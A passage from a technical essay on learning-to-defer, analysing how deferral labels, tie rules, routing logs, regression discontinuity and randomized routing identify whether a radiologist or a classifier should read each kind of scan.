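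The outsider can narrow the range of Δ considerably by also knowing the radiologist's accuracy, β. If ties go to the machine, p01 can't exceed the radiologist's error rate, 1 − β, so Δ is at least q − (1 − β). For the standard films, with q = 0.09 and β = 0.97, Δ is between 0.06 and 0.09, so the radiologist should read them. For the bedside films, with β = 0.60, Δ is between −0.25 and 0.15, which doesn't determine who should read them. With "defer if the machine erred" labels, the classifier's accuracy is 1 − q, so knowing β gives the exact value Δ = β − (1 − q).

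### A fair coin or a third label

Under 0–1 loss, two small changes to the labelling procedure make Δ identifiable. One is to flip a fair coin for every tie. Half the ties then get the label "defer", and since the share of ties is 1 − p10 − p01,

q = p10 + (1 − p10 − p01)/2 = (1 + Δ)/2.

So Δ = 2q − 1, and the optimal policy defers when q is above 1/2. Of every 100 bedside films, 15 get the label "defer" because only the radiologist was right, and about 30 more get it from the coin flip. That makes q = 0.45 and Δ = −0.10. The two clinics with 900 scans, which had identical labels, now have deferral frequencies of 2/3 and 1/3. This doesn't contradict Proposition 5.4, which covers only deterministic tie rules.

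The framework in *Prior-Free Blackwell* (Rosenthal, 2025) explains why adding noise to the labels makes them more useful. It represents a record as a matrix that gives the probability of each message in each state of the world. Even an observer who knows the full distribution of messages can't distinguish two distributions of states if their difference lies in the null space of the matrix, meaning that the matrix maps it to zero.

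The states here are the four possible events on a scan, and a and b can be any probabilities. Suppose we change a few scans that both readers got wrong, so that only the radiologist got a fraction a of them right and only the classifier got the rest right. The frequency q stays the same, because a fraction a of these scans are labeled "defer" both before and after the change. But Δ changes by 2a − 1 for each scan changed, so it stays the same only if a = 1/2. The same argument for scans that both readers got right shows that b must also be 1/2. The fair coin is therefore the only two-label rule of this kind that identifies Δ.

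A coin with a known bias works nearly as well. If it labels a tie "defer" with probability t, and S is the share of scans that are not ties, then Δ = 2(q − t) − (1 − 2t)S. With t = 0.4, Δ is positive for any S when q is above 0.5 and negative for any S when q is below 0.4. Only frequencies between t and 1/2 leave the sign of Δ undetermined. The reviewer needs a randomising device, because someone who labels ties by intuition may favour the radiologist when both readers were right and the classifier when both were wrong, and nobody would know a and b.

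The other fix is to add a third label, "tie". The frequencies of the three labels give p10 and p01 separately, and subtracting them gives Δ. Two sets of ordinary labels on the same scans would also work, one assigning ties to the machine and the other assigning them to the human, because the two deferral frequencies add up to 1 + Δ.

The third label is the better fix, because the coin's noise makes estimates less precise. With n scans, the variance of the estimate of Δ is (1 − Δ²)/n from coin-flipped labels and (p10 + p01 − Δ²)/n from three labels. With the coin, the clinic would need about 2.5 times as many bedside films to get the same precision, and more than nine times as many standard films, because most standard films are ties. The coin is mainly useful when the software that stores the labels accepts only two values.

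Neither repair reveals how accurate the classifier or the radiologist is. Three labels on the bedside films would show that only the classifier was right on 25% and that 60% were ties. The classifier's accuracy could then be anywhere from 25%, if both readers were wrong on every tie, to 85%, if both were right. The clinic would know that the classifier should read these films rather than the radiologist, but not whether it is accurate enough to rely on.

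If each deferral carries a penalty c, the condition for deferring, Δ > c, becomes q > (1 + c)/2 under the fair coin. With a penalty of 0.05, the threshold is 52.5%, so the standard films, at 53.5%, still go to the radiologist. Raising the penalty to 0.10 moves the threshold to 55%, so they no longer go to the radiologist.

When deferral has a cost c, some low deferral frequencies are also enough to rule it out under the fixed tie rules. With ties to the machine, Δ can't exceed q, so there is no reason to defer if q is at most c. The standard films have q = 0.09 under that rule, so a cost of 0.10 rules out deferral. The same test works for "defer if the machine erred" labels. If the classifier errs on 4% of scans and a consultation costs a twentieth as much as an error, even a perfect radiologist would not be worth consulting on every scan of that kind.

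### Losses of different sizes

Flipping a coin settles ties, but when losses are graded, the labels still don't record how much better one reader did. Let D be the machine's loss minus the human's on one case. Deferring is best when the average of D given x is positive, but the frequency of deferral labels given x is the probability that D is positive plus half the probability that it is zero.

In each of two groups of 100 scans, the radiologist does better than the classifier on 60 and worse on 40, so q = 0.6. In the first group, every difference is 1 unit of loss, so deferring all 100 scans to the radiologist saves 60 − 40 = 20 units. In the second, the radiologist is better by 1 unit on the 60 scans and worse by 10 units on the 40, so deferring all of them adds 400 − 60 = 340 units. The second pattern could occur if the radiologist judges the extent of a pneumonia slightly more accurately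 on most scans but misses it completely on the rest.

Adding a third label for ties doesn't help, because neither group has any. A limit on how much the differences vary would help. Let w be the share of cases on which the human does better and l the share on which the machine does, and suppose that every non-zero difference is between m and M in size. Deferring then saves at least w·m − l·M, which is positive whenever w/l is greater than M/m. In both groups w/l is 1.5, so the labels would be enough to establish that deferring is better only if the largest difference were less than 1.5 times the smallest. If one mistake can be ten times as bad as another, the radiologist has to do better on more than ten scans for each one on which the classifier does better to guarantee that deferring is the better choice. When the ratio is too low for that guarantee, the reviewer has to record the size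 of each difference, which a learner can then use to weight the cases.

### Ranking cases under a budget

The clinic needs only the sign of Δ for each kind of scan unless the radiologist's time is limited, in which case it also has to know which kinds benefit most from deferral. *Causal Scoring* (Fernández-Loría, 2022) separates three uses of a score that summarises the effect of an intervention: estimating the size of the effect, classifying cases by whether the effect exceeds a threshold, and ordering cases by effect. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (2024) treats these as separate requirements, and which of them matters depends on the decision. In the clinic, where the intervention is deferral and the effect is Δ, a limit on the radiologist's time calls for ordering the kinds of scan by Δ.

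Frequencies can put the groups in the wrong order. Let ties go to the machine, and take two groups of 100 scans when the radiologist has time for only 100:

| | p10 | p01 | q | Δ | Errors saved by deferring all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Group B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

A clinic that ranks groups by deferral frequency uses its whole budget on group B without reducing the total number of errors, because the radiologist corrects 40 of the classifier's errors on those scans and makes 40 new ones.

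The ranges for Δ can sometimes rule out a mistake like this. When ties go to the machine, group A certainly benefits more than group B if A's lowest possible Δ is above B's highest, which means 2q_A − 1 > q_B. But if q_B is 0.2, q_A has to be above 0.6, so few real groups would qualify. When a fair coin breaks ties, this problem doesn't arise under 0–1 loss, because q increases with Δ and both rank the groups in the same order.

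Even a correct ranking is enough only if the clinic may split a group. Suppose the radiologist can read 100 scans, and the clinic has one group of 60 with Δ = 0.30 and two groups of 50 with Δ = 0.25. Taking the group of 60 and then 40 scans from another group saves 28 errors. If all scans with the same features must be treated the same way, the clinic has no room for a second group after the 60 and saves only 18 errors. Skipping the top-ranked group and taking both groups of 50 saves 25. Choosing whole groups to fit a limit is the knapsack problem. Charusaie and Samadi prove that finding the best deterministic classifier and policy under a budget is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance quickly. This is one of their reasons for allowing randomised policies.

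### Identifying a decision without identifying a distribution

An observer can know which option is best without knowing how much better it is, or how good either option is. Ahadi and Paynabar (2026) distinguish these kinds of knowledge in *Certifying Distributionally Robust Decisions from Projection Observations*, which studies a different problem. Their decision maker chooses the option with the lowest risk, defined as a mean plus a standard deviation, but can measure only certain combinations of hidden factors. In one example, the measurements reveal the mean and variance of two factors but not their covariance, which describes how they vary together. With one set of means, the same option is best for every possible covariance, although the risk of neither option is known. With another set, the best option differs between two possible covariances that produce identical measurements.

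Ahadi and Paynabar distinguish identifying the best option from identifying all the differences in risk, and both from recovering every mean and variance. Records of deferral fall at similar levels:

- A frequency of 90% with ties to the machine identifies the decision. It leaves Δ anywhere between 0.8 and 0.9.
- Coin-flipped labels identify Δ, but not how often each reader alone was right. A frequency of 45% fits p10 = 0.15 and p01 = 0.25, and it also fits p10 = 0.45 and p01 = 0.55 with no ties at all.
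- Three labels identify p10 and p01, but not how the ties divide between both right and both wrong.
- A full record of answers and outcomes identifies all four probabilities.

Ahadi and Paynabar credit the general idea to earlier work, including Kasy's 2016 analysis of how to rank policies when the data only partly determine their effects. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) similarly argues that an inaccurate estimate of a treatment's effect can still lead to the right choice if it falls on the right side of the threshold. Proposition 5.4 therefore needed two distributions with opposite optimal policies, since two that merely shared the same labels would have proved much less.

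In *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments*, AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) measured how often missing information about a distribution affects the decision. In their model, a planner with a limited budget chooses when to help a population. Waiting reveals more about people's risks, but those at highest risk tend to drop out first. For each of 30 simulated settings, the researchers constructed two populations that would produce identical observations. After two periods of observation, no date for helping was best for both populations in 29 of the settings. After four periods, there was no shared best date in only 3 settings, even though the full distribution of risk was still unknown.

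The loss caused by the remaining ambiguity also fell. Among the pairs of simulated populations whose best decisions differed, the loss that no decision rule could avoid was at least 1.37% of the achievable benefit in the median case after two periods, and at least 0.0091% after four. These are lower bounds for selected pairs, so the true unavoidable loss could be larger. But they show that uncertainty about the best decision can matter a lot or very little.

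### Choosing a policy when the sign stays open

When the labels don't determine the sign, a procedure can report that the question is unresolved. Ahadi and Paynabar prove that this is sometimes the only reliable response. Suppose two worlds produce the same data but share no best option, and a procedure may recommend a wrong option with probability at most δ in either world. Then it must return "unresolved" with probability at least 1 − 2δ. If the clinic accepts a 5% chance of a wrong recommendation, a procedure that sees only the labels from the two clinics with 900 scans must return "unresolved" at least 90% of the time.

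Someone must still decide whether a human or the AI reads each scan, even when the data do not identify the best policy. Econometricians call a quantity partially identified when the data narrow it to a set of possible values but not to a single one, and they have studied how to make decisions in that situation. One approach is minimax regret. The regret of a policy in a given world is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for that world. A minimax-regret policy minimizes the largest regret across all the worlds that fit the data.

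Let the clinic send a randomly chosen share s of a kind of scan to the radiologist, and suppose Δ could be anything from L, which is negative, to U, which is positive. If the radiologist is better, the clinic loses by not deferring the rest, and its regret is at most (1 − s)·U. If the classifier is better, its regret is at most s·(−L). Raising s lowers one figure and raises the other, so the best choice makes them equal:

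s = U/(U − L), with a worst-case regret of −L·U/(U − L).

Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, gives the general formula for a choice between two actions, which he proved in 2007. Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, derives it in the form above for choosing treatments. Applying it to deferral labels only requires substituting the ranges for Δ:

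| Cases with the label "defer" | Share to defer | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only the human right, q < 1/2 | q/(1 − q) | q(1 − 2q)/(1 − q) |
| All except only the machine right, q > 1/2 | (2q − 1)/q | (1 − q)(2q − 1)/q |
| Machine wrong, or human right | q | q(1 − q) |

In the two clinics with 900 scans, q = 1/3, so the share is one half and the worst-case regret is 1/6. This splits the 300 extra errors evenly between the clinics, and no other use of the labels guarantees fewer than 150 in each. AlHamidi and colleagues prove more generally that when two worlds produce the same data, every rule's regret in at least one of them is at least half the smallest possible sum of the two regrets. In the clinics, that sum is 1/3 under every rule.

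A shared policy is not strictly a deferral policy r(x), because it treats scans with the same features differently. Manski notes that the mathematics is the same whether a planner randomises one choice for everybody or divides a large population between two treatments, which he calls diversification. In *Statistical inference for statistical decisions*, Manski (2019) describes an application to medical treatments when some outcomes are missing. Unless one treatment is better whatever the missing outcomes were, the minimax-regret rule gives each treatment to some patients.

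Minimax regret protects against the worst case but doesn't guarantee a good result in the actual case. When ties go to the machine, the rule sends about 18% of the bedside films and 10% of the standard films to the radiologist. The clinic's error rate is then about 20.5%, slightly worse than the 20% it gets by never deferring and well above the 16.5% of the optimal policy. This happens because the rule relies only on the labels, which lead it to defer more of the wrong kind of film.

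The recommended deferral share also depends heavily on the tie rule. For the bedside films, it is 18% if ties go to the machine and 67% if they go to the human. It is 30% with "defer if the machine erred" labels and 60% with "defer if the human was right" labels. The films and the two readers are the same in all four cases, and the optimal share is zero. A clinic should ask who chose the tie rule, and why, before acting on such a share.

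The choice of tie rule matters even more for a clinic that uses maximin, picking the option with the best worst-case result, because the tie rule then in effect determines the policy. With "defer if the human was right" labels, the clinic knows that the radiologist is right on 60% of bedside films, while the classifier might always be wrong, so it sends every film to the radiologist. With "defer if the machine erred" labels, the clinic knows that the classifier is right on 70%, while the radiologist might always be wrong, so it sends none to the radiologist.

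Rosenthal (2025) proves a general version of this in *Identification Design*. If all the options have the same worst-case result before any data arrive, whoever designs the record can lead a maximin decision maker to choose any option, whatever the truth is. The clinic meets this condition if, for each reader, nobody has ruled out that the reader is always wrong.

The policy that maximin selects also depends on what the clinic measures. If ties go to the classifier and q is between 0 and 1/2, the radiologist's worst possible accuracy is q and the classifier's is zero, so maximin applied to accuracy sends every case to the radiologist. Maximin applied to the improvement over the classifier sends none, because deferring could make accuracy worse than the classifier's alone. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, find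 that in a broad class of problems, maximin keeps the existing policy regardless of the data.

A Bayesian clinic would assign a probability to each possible value of Δ and choose the reader with the better average result. If it considers all values between 2q − 1 and q equally likely, the average is (3q − 1)/2, so it defers every scan when q is above 1/3 and none when q is below, without needing to divide the scans between readers. A clinic that expects most of the "do not defer" labels to be ties would start deferring at a much lower q. That expectation may be reasonable for two accurate readers, but the clinic cannot get it from the labels. Cui concludes that no rule is optimal in every sense under partial identification, because each is optimal only for the criterion used to derive it.

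All of this assumes that the clinic knows q exactly. With a limited sample, it could put its estimate of q into the formula, which Manski calls "as-if" decision making. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) instead derives minimax-regret rules that account for sampling noise. Applying such a rule separately to each kind of case can still be minimax-regret if no assumption connects the kinds, in which case the clinic could treat bedside and standard films as two separate problems.

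With noisy data, there may also be no single best rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when the range of possible effects is wide enough, infinitely many rules minimise the worst-case regret, and all of them randomise for at least some data. They identify the rule that randomises least often, which in their main example randomises only when the estimated range includes both positive and negative effects. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) squares regret to penalise large regrets more heavily. Under that criterion, the best rule always divides the population, however narrow the range.

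Dividing the scans can also help the clinic learn how the two readers compare, a practical benefit that the regret formula leaves out. If the clinic randomly chooses which bedside films go to the radiologist and later learns the true answers, it can compare the readers' error rates on similar films. It can then replace the cautious share with a policy based on Δ.

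## What the log of a deployed system can show

A clinic that has not run such an experiment usually still has a log from its routing software. At a minimum, the log records the features x of each scan and the decision, "defer" or "do not defer". Such a log looks much like a list of deferral labels but contains less information about the two readers.

A fixed policy computes each decision from x alone, so anyone who knows the policy could fill in the decision column without knowing any diagnoses. Someone who doesn't know the policy can learn from the column only which rule the software follows and how common each kind of scan is. The logged decisions would be the same if the clinic replaced its radiologist with someone who guesses. The frequency of deferral labels narrows the range of Δ, but the logged decisions are compatible with any value of Δ between −1 and 1 for every x.

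We can learn about the readers from the decisions only if we assume that the policy is good. If it is optimal, each "defer" entry means that Δ isn't negative for that kind of scan. But people usually study a log to find out whether the policy is good, so they can't start by assuming it. If the developer compared both readers on a test set before launch, the evidence comes from that test set, and the log adds nothing to it.

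### Adding the outcomes

Suppose the clinic later learns the true answer for every scan, and the log also records the answer from whichever reader handled it. The policy deferred 200 of 1,000 scans to the radiologist, who was right on 160, and left the other 800 to the classifier, which was right on 720.

So the radiologist was right 80% of the time and the classifier 90%. This proves nothing about which of them is better, because the two percentages come from different scans. A policy that works as intended sends the radiologist the scans that the classifier would get wrong, and many of those are hard for anybody. Two invented worlds that produce exactly this log show how little the comparison means:

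| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred scans the classifier would have got right | 120 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Kept scans the radiologist would have got right | 680 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Average Δ on deferred scans | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Average Δ on kept scans | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Errors under the current policy | 120 | 120 |
| Errors if every routing were reversed | 200 | 60 |

The policy sends each group to the better reader in world 1 and to the worse reader in world 2, where reversing it would halve the errors.

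The log does put limits on Δ. On the deferred scans the radiologist's accuracy is 0.8, and the classifier's could be anything from 0 to 1, so the average human advantage lies between 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. On the kept scans the classifier's accuracy is 0.9 and the radiologist's is unknown, which gives a range from 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Weighting the two groups by their size gives the range for all 1,000 scans:

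- lowest: 0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × (−0.9) = −0.76
- highest: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

Each range is 1 wide because one of the two answers is missing for every scan. A longer log would make the 80% and 90% estimates more precise, but it would not narrow the ranges. Each range also includes both positive and negative values unless the reader who handled that group was always right or always wrong on it, so in practice outcomes of this kind never determine the sign of Δ by themselves.

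The log shows that the current policy is 88% accurate, but it gives only a range for the alternatives. Accuracy would be between 16% and 96% if every case went to the radiologist, and between 72% and 92% if none did.

### When the machine's answers are on file

Running a classifier on one more scan takes very little compute, so the clinic can also run it on the deferred scans and store the answers without using them. Palomba and colleagues show that the clinic can then use the log to identify the effect of deferring on the deferred cases. For those scans, it has the human's answer, the classifier's answer and the truth, so it can subtract the classifier's accuracy from the human's.

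Suppose the stored answers show that the classifier would have been right on 130 of the 200 deferred scans. Deferring them gained 30 correct answers, an average effect of +0.15. The clinic can also break the figure down by kind of scan:

| | Scans | Radiologist right | Classifier right | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred scans of kind A | 150 | 125 | 85 | +0.27 |
| Deferred scans of kind B | 50 | 35 | 45 | −0.20 |

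The deferrals of kind B were needless, and leaving those scans with the classifier would have avoided ten errors.

Stored answers can't show which deferrals were missed, because nobody knows how the radiologist would have read the 800 kept scans. For those scans, Δ still lies between −0.9 and 0.1, and for all scans together the range narrows only to −0.69 to 0.11. A clinic that adjusts its policy on this evidence alone can therefore only learn to defer fewer kinds of scan.

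Researchers usually judge a deferral system by comparing its accuracy with that of the classifier alone, here 88% against 85%. Palomba and colleagues prove that this difference equals the average effect on deferred cases multiplied by the share of cases deferred, here 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. Deferral therefore raises accuracy by 3 points across all the clinic's cases and by 15 points on average across the deferred ones. A clinic that has lost the individual answers but knows that the classifier would have scored 85% overall can still recover the 0.15 by dividing 0.03 by 0.2.

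All this assumes that the classifier gives the same answer whether or not anyone uses it, which is true for single scans. The assumption fails for software agents that use a language model to work through a multi-step task. *The Replay Gap* (2026) examines systems that switch between models partway through such a task. A switch changes the situation that every later step starts from, so replaying the old log evaluates the new model in situations it would never have reached. The paper's criticism does not extend to replay for routing single queries.

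Palomba and colleagues tried their method on one synthetic dataset and four real ones. The seven deferral systems they compared differ mainly in what they learn about the human. Selective Prediction uses only the machine's confidence. Compare Confidence, from Raghu and colleagues, adds a separate model of when the human is right. Differentiable Triage, from Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, fits its policy to labels showing whether the human or the machine had the lower loss. The other four, Cross-Entropy Surrogate, One-vs-All, Realizable Surrogate and Asymmetric Softmax, train the classifier and the policy together with different loss functions. They trained each system on 70% of the data, set its threshold on 10% and tested it on the remaining 20%, at target deferral rates from 10% to 90%.

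The table gives the most accurate system for each dataset, at the deferral rate where it did best. The figures come from the paper's detailed results, which in places differ slightly from its main text.

| Task | System | Machine alone | Human alone | Together | Share deferred | Effect on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, two classes | Asymmetric Softmax | 68.9% | 77.2% | 90.0% | 60% | +0.353 |
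| Photographs in ten categories | Compare Confidence | 93.9% | 95.8% | 97.8% | 20% | +0.200 |
| Smooth or non-smooth galaxies | Compare Confidence | 84.3% | 74.3% | 85.6% | 20% | +0.068 |
| Hate speech and offensive language | Realizable Surrogate | 87.8% | 90.8% | 93.0% | 30% | +0.172 |
| Airspace opacity on chest X-rays | Realizable Surrogate | 83.2% | 87.1% | 90.2% | 60% | +0.123 |

Deferring helped on four of the five tasks. On the galaxy task, the effect was not statistically significant after a correction for the hundreds of tests in the study, and it was negative at deferral rates of 40% and above. The human decisions in the real datasets came from annotators, usually one picked at random for each item, so the mistakes are real human mistakes but don't come from a deployed system.

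A system can have a large effect on deferred cases and still perform poorly overall. On the X-rays, Asymmetric Softmax had an effect of +0.887 when it deferred 20% of the scans, compared with +0.209 for Realizable Surrogate. But Asymmetric Softmax's classifier was right only 51% of the time, so almost any human reading improved on it. The whole system was right 63% of the time, compared with 87% for Realizable Surrogate.

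Differentiable Triage did badly on all four real tasks. It did not beat the better of its two readers working alone at any deferral rate. It is the only one of the seven methods that learns its policy from labels showing which reader did better, so the result fits Proposition 5.4. But it also trains its classifier differently, and the experiment can't separate the two possible causes.

The researchers also split the X-ray results by sex. They found statistically significant gains only for men and concluded that deferral benefits male patients but not female ones. Their estimates don't support so sharp a contrast, since with half the scans deferred, the effect was +0.150 for men and +0.127 for women. The test set had fewer than 900 scans, and an effect can miss a strict significance threshold without being zero.

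### Comparing cases at the threshold

Running the machine on the deferred cases may be too expensive or expose sensitive data, or the owner may refuse to release answers that the system never issued. The log then has only one answer for each scan again. For these logs, Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity. Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced this method in 1960 to study how public recognition affects students' chances of winning a scholarship.

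Most deferral systems compute a score for each case and defer if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the clinic's threshold is 0.60. A scan that scores 0.601 goes to the radiologist and one that scores 0.599 stays with the classifier, although the two are nearly alike. If the radiologist is right on 84% of the scans just above the threshold, and the classifier is right on 79% of those just below it, the human advantage at the threshold is about 0.05. In symbols, with K for the score, κ for the threshold and T equal to 1 when the system's answer is right,

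Δ at the threshold = lim(k↓κ) E[T | K = k] − lim(k↑κ) E[T | K = k].

In practice the analyst fits a line to the accuracy on each side and measures the gap where the lines meet the threshold.

The clinic should defer a little more if the radiologist does better at the threshold, and a little less if the classifier does. At the best threshold, the gap between them is zero. But the method doesn't compare them on a scan with a score of 0.95 or 0.10, so it can't detect a kind of scan that the policy misroutes by a wide margin.

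It also needs a lot of data, because it uses only scans near the threshold. With 50 scans on each side, the gap of 0.05 would have a standard error of almost 0.08. On the synthetic data, with about 10,000 test cases, Palomba and colleagues found the expected pattern for Asymmetric Softmax. The estimate was −0.356 when the system deferred 80% of cases, which was too many, and +0.485 when it deferred 40%, which was too few. Between these rates, where accuracy peaked, the estimates of −0.345 and +0.288 had wide margins of error and were not significant, though neither was close to zero. Most estimates on the real datasets were not significant either. One clear exception was Realizable Surrogate on hate speech with 10% of cases deferred, where the gap was +0.348 in favour of the human, which suggests that it should have deferred more.

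The method depends on a continuity assumption. As the score passes the threshold, the expected accuracy of each reader must not jump. Only the identity of the reader may change. Several things can break this:

- The radiologist may try harder on scans that arrive marked as deferred. Palomba and colleagues cite an experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which telling people that a model had deferred a case changed how accurately they judged it. The radiologist's record on deferred scans would then be a poor guide to how the same person would read the rest.
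- Someone who knows the threshold may push cases across it. A technician who wants a human reading could retake a film until its score is high enough, and the scans just above the threshold would then differ from those just below.
- The scores may bunch together, so that a tiny change in score separates very different cases. This happened with the galaxies, where most scores lay close to a single value.

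An analyst can't test the assumption directly without the missing answers, and can only look for signs that it is false. Neither the number of scans nor anything settled before the routing, such as the patients' ages, should jump at the threshold. Accuracy shouldn't jump at a false threshold, an arbitrary score where the reader stays the same. The galaxy data failed most of these checks, so its estimates deserve little trust. The hate-speech data passed all of them. The X-ray data passed the false-threshold check, but the number of scans jumped at several real thresholds, including two close to where accuracy was highest.

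A clinic can estimate the effect of deferral at more than one score if the threshold has varied. Suppose two hospitals use the same classifier and have comparable radiologists, but one defers above 0.60 and the other above 0.80. Scans that score between 0.60 and 0.80 then go to a radiologist in one hospital and to the classifier in the other. Cattaneo and colleagues, cited by Palomba and colleagues, use such differences to estimate the effect across the whole interval, provided that accuracy changes with the score in a similar way at both hospitals.

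### Randomising a small share of the routings

A clinic might instead predict the missing outcomes, for example by training a model on the kept scans to predict when the classifier is right and applying it to the deferred ones. But the policy deferred those scans because they differed from the kept ones, so the model's predictions for them may be unreliable. *Beyond IPS* (2026) studies this problem in online advertising, where companies use old logs to choose between ways of ranking advertisements. Reweighting the training data towards the advertisements that the new rankings would show made the predictions more reliable. More data did not reduce the part of the error that came from advertisements the old system had never shown in comparable circumstances. The paper recommends live experiments for any ranking that would show many such advertisements.

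The log lacks overlap, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of going to the human and some chance of staying with the machine. A fixed policy creates no overlap because, for each x, the chance of going to the human is either 0 or 1. The clinic can create overlap by having the software reverse a small share of its routings at random.

Take a log of 10,000 scans, of which the policy would defer 2,000 and keep 8,000, and let the software reverse 5% of the decisions:

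| | Radiologist right | Classifier right | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans the policy would defer | 1,520 of 1,900 (80%) | 65 of 100 (65%) | +0.15 |
| Scans the policy would keep | 372 of 400 (93%) | 6,840 of 7,600 (90%) | +0.03 |

Within each row, the readers handled comparable scans because chance alone decided who got which. The radiologist was more accurate in both rows. When the rows are pooled without correction, the classifier looks more accurate because most of the radiologist's scans were hard. The classifier was right on 89.7% of the scans it handled, and the radiologist on 82.3%.

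The inverse-probability formula corrects for this. Let D be 1 if a scan went to the radiologist and 0 otherwise, let T be 1 if the answer was right, and let e(x) be the probability with which the software sends such a scan to the radiologist. The estimate of the average human advantage over n scans is

(1/n) · Σ [ D·T / e(x) − (1 − D)·T / (1 − e(x)) ].

A scan that had a 5% chance of reaching the radiologist counts 1/0.05 = 20 times, since it represents itself and 19 similar scans that stayed with the classifier. With these weights, the radiologist's correct answers total 1,520/0.95 + 372/0.05 = 9,040, or 90.4% of all scans, and the classifier's total 65/0.05 + 6,840/0.95 = 8,500, or 85%. The difference is +0.054, which matches the average of the two rows weighted by their size.

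The formula works because the probability that D is 1 is exactly e(x), regardless of who would have been right. Dividing by e(x) therefore cancels that probability on average and leaves the radiologist's accuracy. Under a fixed policy, e(x) would be 0 for any case not sent to the radiologist, so the formula would divide by zero.

This experiment adds only about three errors, since giving 100 hard scans to the classifier causes about 15 extra mistakes and giving 400 easier ones to the radiologist prevents about 12. The radiologist reads 2,300 scans instead of 2,000. The experiment shows that the radiologist would also do better than the classifier on the scans it normally gets, which the clinic could not have learned from ordinary logs. Sending those scans to the radiologist as well would prevent 240 errors in every 10,000 scans, but it would take five times the present number of readings,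 so the clinic may still decide against it.

The estimate of +0.03 has a standard error of about 0.013, nearly all of it due to the small number of scans (400) that went to the radiologist by chance. Reversing 1% of the routings instead of 5% would leave only 80 such scans and raise the standard error to about 0.03, as large as the estimate.

Heavier experimentation can be expensive. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) compared routing rules for systems that learn as they forecast and may consult experts for a fee. Always choosing the option with the lowest predicted cost gave the lowest prediction loss on every series. On data from Delhi, that rule also incurred only 0.004 in fees, while a rule that explored at random incurred 0.140 because it consulted experts on most rounds. A clinic that reverses a fixed 5% of its routings avoids this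 by setting the cost in advance.

Palomba and colleagues reject random deferral as impractical or unethical, arguing that nobody hands cases to experts at random. This objection is strong when either the classifier or the radiologist is known to be much worse, but weaker when the clinic doesn't know which is better, because the fixed policy may already be harming patients. A cautious clinic could randomly defer only scans with scores near the threshold, though it would then learn only about those scans. It could also have the radiologist read a random sample of the scans the classifier keeps too, which produces paired judgements without withholding a reading from any patient.

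### Information the human had and the log lacks

Many logs contain overlap that nobody designed. Suppose a nurse at the clinic can override the software and refer a scan to the radiologist. Scans with the same x then go to different readers. But estimating e(x) from how often the nurse refers them and applying the formula may give a biased result, because the nurse has seen the patient and may act on information that isn't in x.

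Suppose 200 scans have identical features. In 100 of them the patient's condition makes the diagnosis easy, and the radiologist and the classifier are each right 95% of the time. In the other 100, each is right 65% of the time. The nurse refers 80 of the easy cases and 20 of the hard ones to the radiologist, and the classifier reads the rest. The radiologist is then right on 76 + 13 = 89 of 100 scans, and the classifier on 19 + 52 = 71 of 100. In the log, the radiologist appears 18 percentage points more accurate, even though the two are equally good at both kinds of case. Statisticians call the patient's condition a hidden confounder because it affects both who decides and how the case turns out, and the log doesn't record it.

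Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, assume no hidden confounders. In their setting, people made all the past decisions, each a choice of action, such as a treatment or a price. The log contains the reward only for the action taken, which is what "bandit feedback" means. To estimate how a new algorithm would have done, they weight each logged reward r by π(a|x)/π₀(a|x), the algorithm's probability of choosing the logged action a for case x divided by the human's. If doctors gave a drug to a quarter of similar patients, each patient who received it counts four times towards the estimate for an algorithm that always gives it.

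The router then maximises the sum, over past cases, of

d(x)·(r − C) + (1 − d(x))·r·π(a|x)/π₀(a|x),

where d(x) is the probability of asking the human and C is the cost of doing so. The human's part needs no weights, because the log already contains the human's results on every kind of case.

Gao and colleagues tested this on image labels from 18 crowd workers, with a consultation cost of 0.3. The reward was 53.8 for the workers alone, 66.5 for the algorithm alone, and 79.2 for an algorithm and router trained together. With a higher-capacity algorithm, the reward was 77.7 alone and 86.4 with the router, so the humans added less. On a second dataset, of sentences that five workers had each labelled, the combined system did no better than the workers when consultation was free, at 250.3. Choosing a particular worker for each sentence raised the reward to 270.4, and the router learned never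 to choose the least accurate of the five. They state that the method excludes experts with extra information, which would violate its assumption, so it does not apply to the nurse, and probably not to most doctors.

The weights also need overlap. If doctors always gave the same drug to a certain kind of patient, π₀ is zero for every other drug, and no log can show how the others would have worked for those patients. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, suggest treating such consistency as a sign of expertise in fields where that is plausible. They also send cases unlike any in the training data to a human. Both ideas are reasonable, but they bring back the assumption that past decisions were good, and doctors can be consistent because they all make the same mistake.

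Gao and Yin (2025), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, allow for hidden confounders but limit their strength. They use the marginal sensitivity model (Tan, 2006), which assumes that hidden information changes the odds of a decision by a factor of at most Γ from the logged odds for cases with the same x. With Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. With Γ = 4 and a logged probability of one half, the true probability for any individual case lies between 0.2 and 0.8, which matches the nurse's behavior exactly.

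For the nurse's referrals, the radiologist erred on 11% of the scans in the log and the classifier on 29%. The bounds guarantee that the radiologist is more accurate only if Γ is below 29/11, or about 2.6. At Γ = 4, the radiologist's true error rate could be as high as 27.5% and the classifier's as low as 18%. An analyst who thinks the nurse's impressions could quadruple the odds of a referral therefore can't tell from the 18-point gap which of the two is more accurate.

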